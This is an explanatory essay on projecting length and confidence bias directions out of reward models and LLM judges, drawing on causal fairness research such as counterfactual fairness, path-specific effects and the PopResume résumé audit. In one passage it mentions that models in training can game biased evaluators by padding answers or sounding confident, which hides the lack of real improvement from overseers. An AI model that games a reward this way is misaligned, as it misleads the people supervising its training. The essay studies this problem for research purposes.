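# When removing a bias direction from an evaluator also removes legitimate signal

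## Evaluators, bias directions and features that partly track quality

Developers of language models need to judge far more answers than people can judge by hand. A program can check some answers by running code or comparing a number with the known result. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such test, so developers use a second model, called an *evaluator*, to score or compare answers. An evaluator is usually either a reward model, which learns to score answers from examples of human preferences, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade.

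Evaluators often give too much credit for features such as length or a confident tone. One remedy is to find the direction in the evaluator's internal activations that encodes the feature and subtract it. But an answer is sometimes long because it contains something the reader needs, or confident because it is right, so subtracting the direction can also remove information the evaluator needs to judge the answer.

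### Reward models and language-model judges

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for a reward model. People, or other models standing in for them, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits a score r to those choices through the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ wins is

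P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. A score of 4 therefore means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

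The usual reward model starts life as an ordinary language model. As it reads an answer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). The list at the last token of the final layer is the hidden state h, and the score is a weighted sum of its entries:

r = w·h + b.

Here w is a list of learned weights, w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, and b is a constant that cancels when two scores are compared. The score depends on the answer only through h, so h is a convenient place to intervene.

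A language-model judge needs no such training, only a prompt that contains the question, the answer or answers, and grading instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores one answer, picks the better of two, or grades an answer against a reference solution. The judge writes its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. Usually no single w turns an activation into a score, and an edit at an inner layer passes through all the layers above it before it affects the verdict.

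Both kinds of evaluator have three uses. In grading, they score models on benchmarks without an answer key. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score is the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Reward models also help to filter training data, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another*.

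Judges are also used to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a judge that only compares pairs. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. Methods like this learn from differences in reward within a group, so the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers get the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often this happens when a judge supplies the scores. An edit that makes an evaluator less able to tell answers apart weakens the training signal, even when it introduces no new error.

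### Finding a bias direction and projecting it out

A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode a feature along a line through that space, so that answers with the feature lie further along the line than answers without it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from models of single words. The step from the point for "king" to the point for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one vector can stand for gender.

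The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and counterexamples exist. For example, some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form covers only some features, which makes it hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that any such claim is well defined only for a given model, place in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. The definition can matter a great deal. In a network that learned Othello, a linear readout does poorly at telling black stones from white ones but very well at telling "my" stones from "yours". Inside an evaluator, a linear readout might likewise recover one of "number of words" and "more words than the question needs" much better than the other.

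A *bias direction* is a vector in an evaluator's activation space along which the evaluator encodes a suspect feature. The simplest way to estimate one is the difference of means. Take activations from answers that have the feature and from answers that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

p = (mean of h with the feature − mean of h without it), rescaled to length 1.

Fein and colleagues compute p from *matched pairs*, which are two answers with the same content that differ in one feature. For length, they pair a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with a wordier version. For expressed uncertainty, they pair a plain statement of an answer with the same statement after an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". They read the activations at the last token, just before the weights w are applied. The method also works on general language models, at any layer. *How Language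 Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies it at the last token before the model gives its label, and groups the examples by the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The resulting direction therefore tracks what the model treats as valid or plausible, including its mistakes.

With matched pairs, p is the difference between the two answers, averaged over pairs. Subtracting removes whatever the two answers share, but p still includes anything that regularly comes with the extra words. If the wordier answers also tend to spell out a step that the shorter ones skip, p also partly captures spelling out steps.

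*Projection* subtracts from an activation its component along the chosen direction:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

p·h measures how far the activation lies along p, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5 half of the component remains, and at α = 1 it disappears. Above 1 the component changes sign, so an activation on the "long" side of zero moves to the "short" side. To remove several features at once, Fein and colleagues first make their directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each. This does not guarantee that every trace of a feature is gone. Linear concept erasure methods have a stricter aim, which is to stop any linear classifier from recovering the feature.

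For a reward model edited at the last hidden state, putting h′ into the scoring formula gives the effect on the score directly:

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p).

The deduction depends only on how far the answer lies along p and how much weight the reward model gives that direction. Two answers with the same p·h therefore lose the same number of points, even if one is long for a good reason and the other is not.

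### Two long answers

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. A short answer is that most adults can, at the dose on the packet. A second answer adds forty words warning people who take blood thinners or have had a stomach ulcer to ask a pharmacist first, which some readers need to know. A third instead adds forty words about how common headaches are and how widely people use ibuprofen, none of which helps answer the question.

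An example with invented numbers illustrates what projection can do. The hidden state has only two entries, one for length and one for coverage of the risky cases, and the reward model weights both at 1. The short answer is represented as (0, 0), the answer with the warning as (1, 1) and the padded answer as (1, 0), so their scores are 0, 2 and 1. The best answer scores highest, but the padded answer beats the short one by a point only because it is longer.

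If the bias direction is pure length, (1, 0), projection at full strength removes the bonus for padding and leaves the warning's point for coverage, as intended. Suppose instead that the direction came from pairs in which three quarters of the longer answers also covered a case that the shorter ones missed. The average difference is then (1, 0.75), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), and the same projection gives a very different result.

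| Answer | Original score | After removing pure length | After removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, with the warning | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Long, padded | 1 | 0 | −0.12 |

After the mixed edit, the three answers are nearly tied, and the probability that the answer with the warning beats the short one falls from 88% to 51%. An audit that checked only whether long answers still outscore short ones would also make the good edit look worse than the damaging one. After the good edit, the two long answers average 0.5 against 0 for the short one, which looks like leftover length bias. After the damaging edit, they average −0.04, which looks like the bias has been removed.

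Removing a length direction can lose information even if the direction encodes only length. An evaluator might not represent coverage separately and instead use length as a rough proxy for it. It would score the warning and the padding alike even before the removal, but it would still be right on average wherever longer answers tend to be more complete. Removing the length direction takes away that proxy without replacing it.

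### Legitimate signal and unwarranted reliance

Researchers studying text classifiers encountered a version of this problem before reward models were common. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out that researchers had used the word "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. Swapping the director's name in a film review leaves the review's sentiment unchanged, so a classifier should ignore the name. The word "not" doesn't determine the sentiment alone, but deleting it can reverse the meaning, so even an ideal reader has to take it into account. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by necessity, the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed, and sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. The director's name is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

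Length is a *partly informative feature*, meaning that it carries some evidence of quality but also sways verdicts beyond that evidence. Cutting an answer may remove something essential or nothing of value, and adding words may not improve it. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, complete answers, and that such answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. Completeness is a much better reason to rate an answer highly than a hurried reader's impression of thoroughness, but both end up in the same preference data. A well-known judge prompt, which Lambert reproduces, shows the same tension. It lists "depth" and "level of detail" as factors to consider, and a few lines later includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

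Two parts of a feature's influence therefore need separate names. *Legitimate signal* is the part that reflects real differences in quality. *Unwarranted reliance* is the part that remains when quality is held fixed. In the ibuprofen example, the point that the padded answer gains over the short one is unwarranted reliance. (Which influences count as legitimate is partly a normative question, and causal diagrams help to state it.)

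Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat length as the standard case of a partly informative feature. Length contributes to quality through comprehensiveness, but it also correlates with hedging and with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Their formal definitions nonetheless classify each feature as a whole. A feature is spurious if expected true quality, given the prompt and the other features, does not depend on it; otherwise it is structurally relevant. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this does not separate the useful part of a feature from the rest, and that doing so would require stronger assumptions or extra data, such as interventions or gold labels. Projection has the same limitation, since it acts on everything p contains, including any useful signal.

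Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, which is different from wanting scores that are unrelated to length. This aim comes close to removing unwarranted reliance on length in school mathematics, where correctness is most of what matters. It fits open-ended advice less well, because the short ibuprofen answer and the one with the warning could both pass as correct.

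The right amount of confidence also depends on whether the answer is true. For a reward model that is capable at the task, Fein and colleagues propose ranking a correct answer without hedging first, then a correct answer with hedging, then a wrong answer with hedging, and a wrong answer without hedging last. An evaluator that ignored hedging could satisfy this order only with ties between the two correct answers and between the two wrong ones. It would not favour a wrong answer for sounding sure or mark down a correct one for hedging, but it would also give a model no reason to signal doubt when it is about to make a mistake.

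This matters for oversight because evaluators check work that people have no time to check. If an evaluator still relies too much on length or confidence, a model in training can raise its score by padding its answers or sounding sure of itself, and the people in charge see rising scores without better answers. If removing the bias also removes legitimate signal, the warning about blood thinners adds almost nothing to the score, and training does little to preserve it. The second error is easier to miss because the usual sign of trouble, a link between length and score, is gone.

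Several kinds of study provide evidence on which of these outcomes occurs. Some estimate how far length and confidence track quality. Others remove directions from reward models, or steer or edit judges. Still others use retraining or recalibration to try to keep the useful part of a feature while reducing the rest. These studies mostly use a *fixed test set*, which contains answers that researchers collected before the edit. Some also use the corrected evaluator to select answers or train a model. Either kind of test can reveal *overcorrection*, in which the correction lowers true quality by removing too much or penalising the feature.

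## What causal fairness research says about which influences are legitimate

Researchers who study discrimination have long had to separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. A college may admit fewer people from one group because the applicants differ in preparation, because the admissions office is prejudiced, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the admission rates alone. Causal fairness researchers map the routes by which a protected attribute, such as race or sex, affects a decision, and state which are acceptable. A similar problem arises when length and confidence affect an evaluator's scores, but the field's definitions of legitimate influence come from decisions about people.

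### Causal diagrams and an admissions example

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. If an attribute affects a second variable, which in turn affects the decision, the second variable is a *mediator*. A *confounder* affects two variables, and can make them look related when they aren't or hide a relationship that exists.

Suppose a college ranks applicants by an admission score, which starts from a test result. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and group B has worse schools and less access to test coaching. With invented numbers, group membership affects the score by three routes:

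- group → admission score: the college deducts 3 points from every applicant in group B.
- group → coaching → test → admission score: the lack of coaching costs each of them 4 points on the test.
- group → preparation → test → admission score: weaker schooling leaves each of them less prepared, which costs another 6 points on the test.

Preparation also affects how well students do after they arrive, but coaching doesn't. Belonging to group B therefore lowers a student's later performance by 6 points on the same scale.

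The total effect of group on the admission score is a loss of 13 points. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the standard way to split such an effect. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome if the attribute were a but the mediator M took the value it would have had under a′. Then, with E for the average,

direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))],

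and the two add up to the total. The direct effect here comes from changing an applicant's group in the college's records while keeping the test result that the applicant would have earned in group A. That costs 3 points. The indirect effect is the other 10, which pass through the test.

Confounders can hide an effect completely. Nabi and Shpitser describe a hypothetical group of job applicants in which 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a criminal conviction. Employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, so a conviction seems to make little difference. But among men, they hire 6% of those with a conviction and 20% of those without. Among women, they hire 1% of those with a conviction and 5% of those without. Gender affects both convictions and hiring, and the employers' preference for men masks the penalty for a conviction. If convictions were assigned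 at random, the hiring rates would be 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

### Ignoring the attribute, or undoing all its effects

One simple rule is to hide the applicant's group from whoever computes the score. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this rule "fairness through unawareness". In the admissions example, the rule ends the 3-point deduction but leaves the other 10 points in place. The college can't tell the coaching gap from the preparation gap, because the test result combines both.

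Hiding a protected attribute can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sees only the colour overcharges them. If the insurer also knows their race, it can adjust for the group's preference, which removes the overcharge in a linear model.

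Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter rule, *counterfactual fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had the same person belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with attribute a and other features x,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative a′. U stands for the background causes that make this person who they are, and the subscript A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst infers U from what is known about the person, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything that the attribute affects.

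A group B applicant who scored 70 on the test would have scored 80 in group A, so a counterfactually fair admission score adds 10 points to every group B result. The adjustment compensates fully for both missing coaching and weaker preparation, even though preparation affects how students perform later.

Kusner and colleagues go this far because the outcome itself may carry past injustice. A borrower might default on a loan because a prejudiced employer refused them a job, and a lender relying on an accurate prediction of default would then penalize them for that refusal. They tested the rule on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. One counterfactually fair model first subtracted from each earlier grade average and entrance-exam score the part that race and sex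 predicted, and its error was 0.918. Another estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable and had an error of 0.929. The two fair models' errors were 5% to 6% higher than the full model's. How much of that increase counts as a loss depends on what first-year grades measure, and Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex biased those grades too.

### Resolving variables and proxies

Removing every effect of the attribute often goes too far. The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a lower share of women than of men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats department choice as a *resolving variable*, a variable that the attribute influences in a way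 that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects it along any path that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

If the college in the example declares preparation to be resolving, the 6-point loss may stay and the other 7 points must be removed. If it declares the test result to be resolving, the coaching gap also becomes acceptable and 10 points may stay. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the college has to defend its choice of resolving variable on other grounds.

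Researchers disagree even about the causal diagram for the Berkeley case. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe the case as confounding rather than actual discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues instead draw an arrow from gender to department choice, which makes that choice a mediator. Kilbertus and colleagues' version fits better, because department choice can't affect an applicant's gender. It also shows that adjusting for department rests on a moral assumption, that gender may legitimately affect admission through department choice. If a university had steered women away from the less competitive departments, the adjustment would hide part of the discrimination.

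Kilbertus and colleagues also define a *proxy*, the opposite of a resolving variable, as a variable that the attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a name. A sceptic who starts from resolving variables objects to every route that doesn't pass through one, while someone who starts from proxies objects only to routes that pass through a proxy. Proxies also have a practical advantage, because an experimenter can change the name on an application but can't change the applicant's race.

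Data alone can't show which causal routes exist. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can determine, in general, whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof constructs two causal diagrams that generate identical data and have the same variable labelled as resolving. The predictor shows unresolved discrimination in one diagram but not in the other. The data are identical only if the effects are finely balanced, but they argue that designing a predictor can easily produce such a balance.

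They also work out how to remove an influence once the diagram is known. Suppose that a proxy P shifts a useful feature X by β for each unit of P. In their linear case, the fair predictor is

R = λ(X − βP),

where λ is a free weight. It keeps X and subtracts only the part that the proxy caused. β has to be the causal effect of P on X. If the protected attribute affects both, an ordinary regression of X on P mixes the attribute's influence into the estimate and subtracts the wrong amount.

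Removing unresolved discrimination is harder if the predictor can't use the attribute. In the example, the college could compensate for coaching by adding 4 points to every group B result. If it saw only the test scores, it would have to ignore them to keep the coaching gap from affecting admissions, and it would lose their information about preparation. Kilbertus and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their linear model and conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to the attribute can't remove the unresolved influence without also removing the resolved one.

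### Path-specific effects and business necessity

Nabi and Shpitser classify whole causal paths, rather than single variables, as allowed or disallowed. They define discrimination as an attribute's effect along a disallowed path. This is a *path-specific effect*, meaning the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths. To calculate it, an analyst changes the attribute's value along those paths only and keeps its original value along all others.

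The same route can be acceptable for one decision and not for another. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which an employer may reasonably use when hiring construction workers but not accountants. In both cases gender affects the test result and the result affects hiring.

Nabi and Shpitser's method looks for a "fair world", the probability distribution most similar to the observed data in which the disallowed effect is zero or within a chosen tolerance. This works only if the data and the assumed causal diagram determine the size of that effect. If they don't, Nabi and Shpitser would rather add assumptions or admit failure than apply an improvised correction that might preserve the discrimination.

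In the admissions example, a path-specific rule could disallow the direct and coaching routes and allow the one through preparation. The rule does not limit how much preparation counts. A college could double the weight it gives to preparation, so that group B lost 12 points by that route, and still comply.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, fill this gap. They note that earlier path-specific work, including Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019), requires disallowed effects to be zero but leaves allowed ones open. They borrow the legal idea of *business necessity*, under which an employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a group if the job requires it. For each route i from the attribute X to the prediction Ŷ of a true outcome Y, their rule is

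- effect of X on Ŷ along route i = 0, if business necessity does not cover the route;
- effect of X on Ŷ along route i = effect of X on Y along route i, if it does.

The difference in preparation lowers group B's later performance by 6 points, so it should lower their admission score by 6 points. Lowering the score by 12 points would exaggerate a real difference, and lowering it by 2 would understate it. The table compares the definitions, assuming that the college can adjust for group and otherwise keeps the same weight on preparation.

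| Rule | Points group B still loses | Treatment of the preparation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 13 | Counts in full |
| Group hidden | 10 | Counts in full, as does the coaching gap |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0 | The college compensates for it in full |
| Preparation as a resolving variable | 6 | May count |
| Path-specific rule | 6 | May count, at any weight |
| Business necessity | 6 | Must count as much as it affects performance |

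The choice of allowed routes also connects two statistical standards of fairness. Statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of group. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both if the outcome differs by group. Plečko and Bareinboim show that allowing no routes leads to statistical parity and allowing all of them leads to predictive parity. Most real decisions allow some routes but not others.

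They apply the rule to COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They imagine a court that lets predictions reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups, but not race itself or its effects through criminal record and current charge. Changing race from white to non-white directly raised the predicted risk by 6 percentage points (±3), although the direct effect on actual reoffending was close to zero. The indirect effect through record and charge raised the predicted risk by 7.7 points. This fails the rule, which requires an effect of zero through any route the court disallows. If the court had allowed this route, the target would have been 5.1 points, which is the route's effect on actual reoffending.

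A score can pass this test and still lead to very unequal decisions. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company whose managers used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained to match those rates gives every woman a score of 49% and every man a score of 51%. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women, turning a 2-point gap into a 100-point gap. They therefore distinguish weak business necessity, which allows only the gap already present in the outcome, from strong business necessity, which also allows the gap that the cutoff adds.

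### The objection that everyone can end up worse off

All these rules restrict how a decision may depend on the attribute, without directly accounting for what the decision achieves. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that this often backfires. They consider a college with a limited number of places and a set of people who judge its admissions policy. These people all value graduation and agree on how to rank applicants within each group, but they may give different weights, zero or more, to diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, with the same limit on places, that they all prefer.

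Their main theorem covers several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. Under mild conditions, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that met each definition they tested produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some alternative. The efficient policies set a cutoff for how promising applicants in each group must be and admit those above it.

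Path-specific fairness can force the college to hold a lottery. Suppose the college sees only race and test score, and the rule disallows the route from race to the test through unequal educational opportunities, apart from preparation. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 80%. If this applicant were of a different race, they might have had any of many test scores. Fairness requires the average chance of admission across those possible scores to be 80% too. Since nobody has a chance above 80%, the average can reach 80% only if every applicant in the other group has exactly that chance. The same argument then extends to everybody else, so the college must admit all applicants with the same probability, which is set by the number of places.

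The lottery result holds only if race affects different people's test scores by different amounts. In the invented example, the lack of coaching lowers every group B applicant's score by exactly 4 points, so the college can satisfy the path-specific rule with a cutoff 4 points lower for group B. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such uniform effects to be rare. The lottery result also doesn't apply to versions of the rule that compare averages over broader categories of applicants instead of people with identical features, although the domination result usually still does. If the college also knows a feature that race doesn't affect, such as age in the paper's example, the rule lets the college select only on that feature, which is hardly better than a lottery.

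One reply is that the theorem measures success by graduation, and Kusner and colleagues had already argued that measured outcomes can themselves reflect injustice. If a college's teaching or grading disadvantages one group, a policy that produces more graduates is not clearly better. This reply is strong when there is independent evidence that the outcome is biased, but much weaker when the outcome is something like whether a treatment cured a patient.

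Another reply is that the theorem covers only people who care solely about who is admitted and who graduates. Someone who also cares whether each applicant was treated the same regardless of race need not prefer the alternative policy. Binkyte and colleagues point out that discrimination law often applies this principle, since courts ask whether a person would have had a different outcome but for the protected characteristic. The theorem shows that following the principle can lead to both fewer graduates and less diversity, but not that the people who hold it are mistaken.

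Nilforoshan and colleagues would include the value of diversity directly in the goal and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. They admit that this requires estimating the effects of each decision and agreeing on how to value them. Their approach still needs causal reasoning, but uses it to predict consequences rather than to forbid certain causal paths. Their objection is most serious when a constraint discards information needed for the decision, as the lottery does with test scores.

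### PopResume: separating qualifications from proxies

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used path-specific effects to audit language models that screen job applications. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, because real résumés rarely have reliable demographic labels and many earlier tests inserted names or other signals in ways that broke their natural links with education and experience. They treated education and years of experience as job-relevant, and names and home states as proxies.

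Each model scored a candidate's suitability from 0 to 100 based on a résumé and a job description. For gender and for race, Yu and colleagues split the attribute's effect on the score into an effect through job-relevant qualifications, one through proxies, and a direct effect through neither. Because qualifications and proxies may influence each other, the size of each indirect effect depends on which is changed first, so the researchers averaged over both orders. They tested four models on text résumés and four on résumé images, with and without a photo. Across five occupations and two attributes, this gave 120 cases.

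In 53 of the 120 cases, both the job-relevant and the proxy effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 6 cases showed an effect through qualifications alone, and another 6 showed one through proxies alone. A screener that uses a candidate's qualifications therefore often responds to names or addresses as well, and a single figure for the gap between groups would mix the two. In 6 cases, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled, so an audit that compared only average scores would have found nothing wrong.

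Of the 80 cases in which the résumé neither stated the attribute nor included a photo, 49 still showed a direct effect. Yu and colleagues infer that the models guessed the attribute from other details, such as names. The only evidence of gender available to a text-only screener was the résumé's text, and the analysis grouped some detailed variables into broad categories, so some of the direct effect may be proxy influence that those categories failed to capture. But removing the explicit label still did not stop the attribute from affecting scores. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

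The models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were small or already dated by 2026, so the counts are weak evidence of how current screeners behave. The method also needs checking. Yu and colleagues suggest building models with a known bias along one route and testing whether the method's estimates recover it, but they leave this to later work.

PopResume also has no measure of how well applicants would do the job. It can estimate how much of a gap passes through education and experience, but not whether the screener gives those qualifications the right weight. A screener that greatly overvalued an extra year of experience would still appear to rely on a job-relevant route. Plečko and Bareinboim's matching rule would catch the error, but it requires data on the true outcome as well as the screener's scores.

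## Causal diagrams for length and confidence in an evaluator

A causal diagram for an evaluator can follow the admissions example, with the suspect feature in place of the protected attribute, the verdict in place of the admission score, and the answer's true quality in place of the student's later performance. The hard part is deciding how the feature relates to quality. Several arrangements are plausible for length, and a correct verdict depends on different things in each.

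### Four diagrams for length

In each diagram below, quality affects the verdict, as it should. Length also affects the verdict directly, because the evaluator is biased toward long answers. The diagrams differ in what connects length with quality.

- Sway only: nothing connects them.
- Common cause: length ← thoroughness → quality.
- Room for content: length → content → quality.
- Wanted length: length → quality.

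"Full removal" here means an edit after which the evaluator's scores have no relation to length across the answers it grades.

If length only affects the verdict, it varies because some writers use more words than others to say the same things, and the extra words make an answer neither better nor worse. A correct verdict depends only on quality, and length carries no information about quality, so removing the length direction completely loses no legitimate signal. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar diagram, with a direct arrow from length to the human preference label that represents the raters' own bias. It treats length as something a good reward model should ignore.

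Thoroughness can be a common cause of length and quality. A writer who considers who shouldn't take ibuprofen produces a better and longer answer. Adding filler doesn't improve an answer, and cutting it does no harm. A correct score therefore depends on thoroughness and the other parts of quality, and length adds nothing once those are known. But thorough answers are longer, so correct scores will be correlated with length. Fully removing length from the scores forces that correlation to zero, which also removes part of the credit for thoroughness.

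In other cases, length comes first and affects quality through content. An app might limit answers to 40 words, which leaves no room for the warning about blood thinners, while a limit of 80 words would leave enough. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an enthusiastic customer who writes a longer and more detailed product review, which other customers find more helpful. A correct verdict depends on the content, which is a resolving variable. Only the direct path from length to verdict should be removed, but full removal also cuts the path through content.

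Finally, readers may want a certain length for its own sake. Some ask for a 100-word summary and others for a detailed explanation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, yet concedes that such requests create a real link between length and preference, and leaves open whether human preferences are ever entirely independent of length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write the reward for an answer with conciseness z as

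R = β(z − γ)²,

where β and γ depend on the task. With β negative, the reward peaks at z = γ, and they expect the best level of conciseness to be higher for a summary than for creative writing. Fifty more words bring one answer closer to what the reader wants and push another past it, so no constant bonus or penalty for length is correct. After full removal, an evaluator would have trouble telling whether an answer kept to the requested 100 words.

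Real answers probably mix all four. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) let content and length affect each other in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, because what a writer says and how extensively they say it both shape the answer.

### Why no fixed weight on confidence is right

The value of a confident tone depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the four cases in the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed get scores from 3 down to 0: correct and plain 3, correct and hedged 2, wrong and hedged 1, wrong and plain 0. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t be 1 for a plain, confident tone and 0 for a hedged one. Then

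ideal score = 1 + c + t(2c − 1).

A plain tone adds 1 to the value of a correct answer and subtracts 1 from the value of a wrong one. If an evaluator gives tone a constant positive weight, it misorders the two wrong answers, and if the weight is negative, it misorders the two correct ones. Removing tone completely sets its weight to zero, which leaves both pairs tied.

The average effect of tone also depends on the questions. If a proportion p of the answers is correct regardless of tone, the average effect of a plain tone is 2p − 1. That is +0.6 when 80% of answers are right, zero when half are, and −0.6 when 20% are. A developer who studied tone on a test set where half the answers were right would conclude that it didn't matter, although it matters for every answer. An evaluator that isn't sure whether an answer is correct should give a plain tone a weight of 2q − 1, where q is its estimate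 of the probability that the answer is right.

Joshi and colleagues built a small task with the same structure. The input was a sequence of ten symbols, and the label was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or the symbol "2" appeared somewhere, but not both. On balanced data, the presence of a "2" does not predict the label by itself, but deleting it flips the label. In the networks they trained, this feature stayed easy to read from the internal representation even when it was uncorrelated with the label. In a companion task, where the "2" did not affect the label, the feature became harder to read as its correlation with the label weakened.

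They also tested removal on a real task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The proportion of words the two sentences share is a clue that misleads on its own but helps in combination with others. They repeatedly projected this word overlap out of a classifier's representation, and by about 300 rounds a linear readout could recover little of it. Accuracy on the hardest group of examples dropped sharply at the same point. Removing an irrelevant punctuation mark in the same way made little difference.

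A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its hidden state, so the model can treat tone correctly only if earlier layers have combined tone with correctness into a separate feature, something like "the tone fits the facts". An edit at the last layer can spare that feature if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the tone direction. An edit at an earlier layer may remove tone before the network has combined it with correctness.

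### Counterfactual invariance

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two meanings of "spurious correlation". One is statistical: no single feature should predict the label by itself. The other is causal: a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Veitch and colleagues turn the causal idea into a requirement on a predictor. Let X be an answer, Z its length, and X(z) the answer that the writer would have produced had the length been z, with everything else the same except what length itself affects. An evaluator f is *counterfactually invariant* to length if

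f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all lengths z and z′.

Veitch and colleagues split the input X into three parts. Length doesn't affect the first part. It affects the second part, such as padding, which has no effect on the label. It also affects the third part, such as the extra content in a longer review, which does affect the label. An evaluator that is invariant to length can use only the first part. They prove that it leaves out the extra content even when that content would be useful in every setting where someone might use the evaluator.

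An evaluator should therefore be invariant to length in the sway-only and common-cause diagrams, but not if length gives room for content or readers want length for its own sake. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function that is invariant to a feature can't use anything the feature affects. If length affects everything about an answer that an evaluator could use, the only invariant evaluator gives every answer the same score.

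Nobody can observe how the same writer would have answered at another length, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences of invariance that they can check in ordinary data. Those consequences depend on how the data were generated.

- If raters judge finished answers, and some outside cause raises both length and ratings, an invariant evaluator's scores must be independent of length. An example would be a chat service that gives longer answers and whose users also click "helpful" more readily.
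- If the label came before the text, scores must be independent of length among answers with the same label. This happens when a developer decides that an answer should be wrong and then has a model write it. The same condition holds if the collection process alone created the link between length and quality, for instance by keeping only answers that were either short or excellent.

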